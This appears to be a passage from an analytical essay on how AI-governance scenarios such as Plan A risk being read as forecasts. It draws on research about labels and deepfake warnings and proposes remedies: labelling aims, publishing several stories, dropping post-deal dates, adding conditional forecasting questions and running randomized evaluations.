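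Even specialists sometimes confuse "projections" with "predictions", and a legislator's assistant is unlikely to be more careful. In a survey of climate scientists, about 29% of respondents associated "projections" with probable developments, contrary to the field's guidelines, and about 20% associated "predictions" with merely possible ones.

The best experiments on labels concern pictures and videos made with AI. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in an image's main implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger reduction would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile, so labels help but leave most of the belief in place.

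In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied people who had seen an explicit warning. In one of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a video of a fictional official, and most heard him admit to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt |
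|---|---|
| A video in which noise hid the confession | −0.29 |
| A fake confession with no warning | 2.14 |
| A fake confession after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| A fake confession after a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Many more people believed the video was fake after the specific warning than after the general one, yet the two groups' ratings of guilt hardly differed. Across the experiments, the video influenced even participants who said they believed the warning. A second 2026 paper, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also found that a specific warning only partly reduced a fake video's effect. If scenarios work the same way, a reader could correctly describe Plan A as a recommendation and still overestimate how likely its events are.

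The comparison is imperfect. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have played along with the story because the official was fictional. A fake confession is also no evidence of guilt, whereas a scenario can contain good arguments that should change a reader's mind. And the participants saw the warning immediately before the video, so the experiments don't show how many people would notice a footnote.

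Labels may also lose their effect over time. Appel and Richter gave 81 people either a control story or a fictional story containing true and false claims about the real world. The false claims were persuasive at first, and more so among people tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but not two weeks later. They may have remembered the claims better than where the claims came from. In another experiment, stories about controversial political issues changed readers' attitudes about equally whether the text looked like news or fiction, and with or without a notice that it was meant to persuade.

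Stronger disclaimers can do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a genuine confession, a general warning about deepfakes lowered the average rating of guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. A scenario team that fills its report with general warnings may likewise make readers doubt its best-supported claims. The team would do better to attach warnings to the claims that need them and repeat those warnings in the summary, which is the part people share.

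### Separating aims from expectations

A label on a whole document doesn't show which parts of the vision its authors want and which they merely expect. The difference is hard to mark in a story. In its essay on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project notes that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

To keep a vision from being taken for a forecast, its authors can list the important events and label each one as something they recommend, something they expect to follow, or a detail they invented for the story. In Plan A, the American offer to China is a recommendation, China's acceptance is an expectation, and the year 2040 is an invented detail. Critics can then argue that the offer is unwise or present evidence that China would not accept it.

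The team has published something like this in its "Plan A Assumptions" supplement, but Mowshowitz reports that many readers still struggled to tell which parts were aims and which were meant to be realistic. Either they didn't see the supplement or it didn't help them enough. A team could test whether a list helps by putting it on the first page for half of its test readers, then asking all of them which events the authors recommend. Without such a test, putting a short list at the front seems better than putting a long one at the back.

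A list of aims makes a coalition harder to hold together because it shows where allies disagree. People who support Plan A for its transparency and those who support it for its inspections can both praise the story. Once the authors write down that companies must publish almost all their research, some of those people will leave. A coalition may reasonably put off writing the list during early talks, but not once it starts asking people to sign.

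### More than one story

Publishing several scenarios can show that none of them is the forecast, but readers tend to focus on only some of them. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, the IPCC published six emissions scenarios in 1992, and nearly all later studies used only one or two. When authors offer a high, a middle and a low case, readers often take the middle one as a confident projection. To avoid this, many scenario developers provide an even number.

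Adding a dramatic case has its own risks. In 2002 a planning office in the US Defense Department asked the consultancy Global Business Network to study the security effects of abrupt climate change. The consultants imagined Atlantic currents largely shutting down after 2010, and shortages of food, water and energy creating 400 million migrants by 2020. They acknowledged that this pushed the limits of plausibility, but thought it useful as a worst case. In 2004 the London Observer presented the study as a secret report and used it to criticise American climate policy. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests publishing extreme cases alongside several moderate ones.

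The most useful second story for a vision is probably one in which governments adopt the plan and it fails. Such a story shows that adoption doesn't guarantee success, and people can use it to improve the plan. Plan A discusses some failures of this kind, including aggressive Chinese cheating and regulators who approve flawed safety cases. The AI Futures Project also says it writes many scenarios partly to avoid becoming too attached to one.

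The evidence on whether publishing several stories improves readers' estimates is mixed. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome reduced bias, while Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to every outcome they explored. A team that publishes several stories should therefore remind readers that the probabilities of rival outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. It should also expect the stories to weaken its campaign somewhat, because supporters will find it harder to rally around several possibilities than around a single goal.

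### Taking out the dates

Richard Ngo, who advised the Plan A team, recommended removing every date after the US-China deal takes effect. He thought the pace from then on should depend on things nobody can predict, such as how quickly safety research advances and what citizens vote for. He also feared that many people would reduce the plan to the single claim that humanity should hand power to AI by 2040. He would prefer a much slower handover.

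Mowshowitz replied that nobody can tell a story like this properly without dates. He argued that critics would first object to their absence, and would be right to. He also thought that people who stop at the headline would never have engaged with the content, and that a date might draw some of them in.

Mowshowitz has a strong case for including dates in the years before the deal. A funder who wants inspection equipment ready for 2029 needs to know when engineers must start, and a prediction without a date can't turn out wrong. But Ngo didn't propose removing those dates. After the deal, a calendar implies that governments should move on when the year arrives, even though the plan's safety depends on their waiting for good evidence. Alexander's remark that people should wait until 2100 if necessary suggests that at least one contributor agrees with Ngo about this.

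The scenario could use calendar years up to the deal and then count years from it, with conditions for each stage. An economist could still calculate growth using "Year 6," and a regulator would know to wait for a condition such as "when outside evaluators accept the safety case." The scenario would need a different title, which might attract fewer readers, as the *AI 2027* team feared when it chose its own. Nobody has tested whether readers would dismiss a partly undated scenario. A team could test this cheaply by showing dated and partly undated versions of the summary to different groups of congressional staff and asking whether they took it seriously and what they thought it recommended.

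### Adding forecasting questions

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners imagine several futures, then write clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which future is arriving. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer and revise their estimates as news comes in. The scenarios help planners ask about things they might have overlooked, and the forecasts keep them from treating every vivid possibility as likely.

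CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* similarly recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections", though CFG gave no likelihoods for its own scenarios. Metaculus, the Foresight Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute have all tried parts of the method on AI. Their projects show that teams can write suitable questions, but not that the questions make people less likely to mistake a story for a forecast. Testing that would require a comparison with people who had only the story.

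The method works for visions too. Suppose a coalition wants a verified US-China limit on AI training by the end of 2029. It could split the vision into three steps that anyone can check. The probabilities here are invented.

| Step | Question | Chance if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By the end of 2027, have both governments agreed in writing to negotiate about data-centre inspections? | 30% |
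| 2 | By the end of 2028, have inspectors from each country visited a large data centre in the other? | 40% |
| 3 | By the end of 2029, have both governments put a limit on training into force? | 50% |

The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. The governments might also reach a limit without taking the first two steps in time. If that has a 2% chance, the total chance of a limit is 8%.

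Each step's chance must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the first step has happened might give the second a 13% chance and the third 8%. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.13 × 0.08 gives about 0.3%, roughly a twentieth of the right answer, because it counts the difficulty of the early steps several times. Splitting a plan into many steps can also make the estimate too low if the forecaster forgets how much each success would improve the odds of the next.

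If the governments take the first step, the chance of completing the other two is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A supporter can announce that figure as progress without claiming that the deal is likely. The coalition can also use the numbers to decide where to focus its work. Raising the first step's chance by ten percentage points would raise the chance of all three from 6% to 8%, while the same increase in the third step would raise it only to 7.2%.

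Forecasting questions have drawbacks. If the governments never agree to negotiate, nobody will learn whether 40% was a good estimate for the second step. Officials may also sign an empty agreement to negotiate so they can report a success. Coalition members have a motive to give high estimates, so outsiders with a record of accuracy should make the forecasts.

### How to test a claim of commitment

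These safeguards are worth the effort only if people commit themselves without being misled about how likely the vision is. A coalition could test both the commitment and the beliefs. Suppose a foundation that wants organisations to accept AI inspections finds 120 that are willing to attend an exercise. It invites 60, chosen by lot, to attend now and offers the other 60 a place a year later. Because chance decides who goes first, the second group is a better comparison than organisations that were too busy to attend.

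Before the exercise, an outside evaluator privately asks both groups which measures their organisation would accept and on what conditions, how many of the other organisations they expect to accept them, and how likely an agreement is by a given date. The evaluator asks again just after the exercise and a year later. The answers should stay private because people may find it harder to change a position they have announced publicly. Ho and colleagues' paired comparisons could help when a question has several possible outcomes.

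The evaluator also records what each organisation commits to do, and after a year counts the commitments it has kept. Each commitment should be written, dated and easy to check, such as admitting an inspector to a particular site by June. Whoever does the counting should not know which organisations attended the exercise.

If 24 of the 60 organisations that attended kept such an undertaking, against 12 of the 60 that waited, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 36. With only 15 organisations in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance. Most AI workshops have been about that small, so organisers would have to combine results from several.

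Under this design, organisations in the second group may hear what the first group has promised and decide to join, which would make the exercise look less effective than it was. Running the exercise in some industries or countries and not in others would reduce this problem. An evaluator cannot randomly assign the American and Chinese governments to groups, so an evaluation of talks between them would have to rely on records from before and after the talks.

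Participants may have good reason to raise their estimates of the chance of an agreement, since one is more likely once 24 organisations have accepted inspections. To check whether the exercise also misled them, the evaluator can give independent forecasters the list of undertakings without the scenario and compare their estimates with the participants'.

| Undertakings kept, compared with the second group | Participants' estimates, compared with independent forecasters' | Most likely explanation |
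|---|---|---|
| More | About the same | The exercise produced commitment without distorting the odds |
| More | Much higher | It produced commitment, perhaps by making success look too likely |
| No more | Much higher | Participants took the vision for a forecast and did little about it |
| No more | About the same | It had little effect on either |

If participants' average estimate of the chance of an agreement rose from 10% to 14%, and the independent forecasters also said about 14%, the 12 additional organisations would have kept their promises with a realistic idea of the odds. If participants instead said 35%, the foundation should tell them about the forecasters' lower estimate before asking them for anything more, and see how many stay.
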